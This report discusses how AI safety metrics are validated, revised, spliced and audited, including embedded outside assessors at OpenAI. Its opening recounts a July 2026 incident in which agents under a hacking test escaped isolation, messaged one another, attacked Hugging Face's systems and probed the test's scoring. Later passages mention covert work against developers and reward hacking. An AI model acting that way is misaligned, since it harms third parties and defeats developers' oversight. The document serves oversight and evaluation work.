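Evaluators can also ask whether a metric gave warning of later incidents. The best-known case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked.

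None of the recurring scores on OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub directly measured whether agents would leave their test environment. The scores covered forbidden content, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicts between instructions. The tests of conflicting instructions came closest, because an agent that leaves its test environment is going beyond what its developer intended. But those tests are weak evidence of what hundreds of agents will do over several days when no user is urging them to misbehave.

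On June 26, shortly before the breach, METR (2026) published an outside evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR warned that its measurement of the model's ability on long software tasks depended heavily on its own methodological choices. This kind of evaluation measures what a model can do, not whether it will attack a stranger's systems unprompted.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in making this argument, since it was preparing to work inside AI companies, but the point about timing is sound because scores published at release come too late to warn of what a model does before then.

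OpenAI also publishes many results outside the hub, and one of them may look like a warning in hindsight. That would be weak evidence for the indicator. Suppose a company publishes 20 indicators that have nothing to do with incidents, and each has a 10% chance of looking alarming in any quarter. The chance that at least one looks alarming just before an incident is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%.

Evaluators should write down in advance which indicators they expect to change before which kinds of incident, and count the quarters in which an indicator changed but no incident followed. A single incident is not enough to validate a metric, though it can reveal a danger that nobody was measuring.

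### Revising a metric

When a check shows that a metric is wrong, its publisher has to correct or replace it without confusing people who follow the trend. METR, for example, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In March 2026 METR published a correction that lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

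In January METR had put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, a 20% reduction equals about 29 days of progress, so the correction leaves the broad trend intact. Comparing old figures with new ones could still mislead readers. If the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5, its corrected horizon would be 256 minutes. A later model with a corrected horizon of 512 minutes would have twice the horizon of Opus 4.5, but a reader who compared 512 with the original 320 would see a rise of only 60%.

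Publishers can prevent this by running the old and new versions on the same models and publishing both sets of results. Williams and colleagues similarly published their results at three stages, and disclosed that they had at one point copied a rate of 267.7 per 100,000 as 74. Correcting the mistake turned their method's slight advantage over the simple forecast into a slight disadvantage. They also used recalculated test scores for GPT-5, because OpenAI had changed its graders since publishing the originals.

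#### Why scores cannot simply be spliced

A publisher may be tempted to join the two versions into one unbroken line. Suppose a model scores 92% on an old refusal test and 61% on a harder replacement. The publisher could multiply every new score by 92/61 to put it on the old scale. If the next model scores 70% on the new test, its converted score is

70% × 92 / 61 ≈ 106%,

which is impossible. Other conversions give different answers.

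| What the publisher assumes stays constant between the tests | Converted score |
|---|---|
| The ratio of the scores | 106% |
| The gap of 31 points | 101% |
| The ratio of the failure rates, 8% and 39% | 93.8% |
| The ratio of the odds of passing | 94.5% |

The last two scores are possible, but there is no evidence that either is right. Each conversion depends on a single model. If a different model had scored 92% on the old test and 75% on the new one, the failure-rate method would convert the same 70% to 90.4%. The old test may also be too easy to separate the two models, in which case no formula can recover what it would have shown.

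It is safer to keep separate lines for the old and new tests, and to extend the new line backward by running older models on the new test. This works only if the developer has kept those models in working order. The developer can also keep running the old test for a few releases so that readers can see whether the two lines move together.

#### Rules for retiring a metric

Publishers should set the rule for retiring a metric before they know whether the next result will be embarrassing. The rule could require retirement when three releases in a row score above 99%, when scores on the published half of a test exceed those on the secret half by more than 5 points, or when the metric too often fails to predict whether real harm will rise or fall.

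The last rule needs a pass mark, and any pass mark will sometimes pass a useless metric or fail a useful one. Suppose evaluators check 12 times whether the metric correctly predicted if harm would rise or fall. A useful metric would be right 80% of the time, and a useless one 50%.

| Predictions the metric must get right | Chance of keeping the useful metric | Chance of keeping the useless metric |
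|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 98% | 39% |
| 9 of 12 | 79% | 7% |

A publisher with few alternatives might choose the lower mark, while a regulator that attaches penalties to the metric would want the higher one. Twelve comparisons could take years if each release provides only one. OpenAI got 27 comparisons from three releases by looking at nine categories in each, although results for related categories tend to be correlated.

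### Comparability and validity

Every revision to a metric makes its new values harder to compare with its old ones. A flawed metric can be worth leaving alone, because it can be wrong by a constant factor and still show the trend correctly. For example, if a reporting system always records 40% of incidents, the recorded number will halve when the actual number does.

A recorded trend becomes misleading when the share of incidents recorded changes a lot, as it would if engineers doubled a monitor's recall. Small changes distort the trend less. If the real number of incidents falls by 50% while recall slips from 40% to 36%, the recorded number falls by 55%, which is close enough for most purposes. A publisher can therefore keep a flawed series as long as regular audits show that its error is stable. Without audits, nobody can tell a stable error from a growing one, even in a long series.

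People also use metrics for different decisions. A legislator who wants to know whether self-regulation is working needs several years of comparable figures. A hospital deciding whether to use a model next month needs the most valid figure and has little need for past ones. Publishing the old and new versions of a metric together for a time meets both needs.

Frequent revision is also risky because a company could replace a metric whenever its results turn bad. California's regulators made the final decision to drop disengagement reports, though the industry had lobbied for the change. A developer that sets its own metrics has no such check unless someone outside the company approves the revision or at least sees the figures for both the old and new metrics. When audits show that a metric no longer tracks harm, the argument for keeping it is weak, because a long record of the wrong quantity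 gives readers too much confidence.

### Who does the checking

Random audits and secret tests both require someone with access to private data and the freedom to publish unfavorable results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors use non-public information to verify developers' safety claims. Auditors would define their own metrics instead of just confirming the company's, and would protect their criteria against gaming. Each finding would list its assumptions and expire automatically if an important one stopped being true.

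The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matched the best practice in AI at the time, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier developers generally. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon, where auditors would see more private information and rely less on the company's own statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

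Brundage and colleagues also want disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, and a body that audits the auditors. This body would resemble the board that oversees the accounting firms of American public companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more auditing, which is another reason to want such a body.

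*Trust but Verify* reports that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and annual audits are due to begin in Illinois in 2028. A yearly audit can examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions. It is less suited to model scores, because a developer that releases a model every three months will have replaced the audited model four times by the next audit.

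Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes commitments frontier developers made in September 2026 to allow faster checks by giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent problems.

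In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the most direct check on indicators. Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

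| Assessor | Assignment | What it could reveal about OpenAI's indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Covert attempts to work against developers | Whether monitors would detect such attempts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Problems that don't show in the models' answers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Failures that existing tests and monitors missed |
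| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Whether the tests measure what they claim to |

Critics said this fell short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

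The publication rules are more encouraging. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report any refusal to confirm. By contrast, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. NPR describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators face potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

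Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure that assessors' access produces useful results. The number of assessors inside a company and the number of documents they may read are inputs, and both can grow without anyone learning whether the company's metrics track harm. An assessor who can read every transcript but reads only those the monitor flagged will learn nothing about what it missed. An assessor with only one month's logs could estimate how much the monitor missed by reading a random sample of transcripts, provided that the assessor, not the company, selects the sample.
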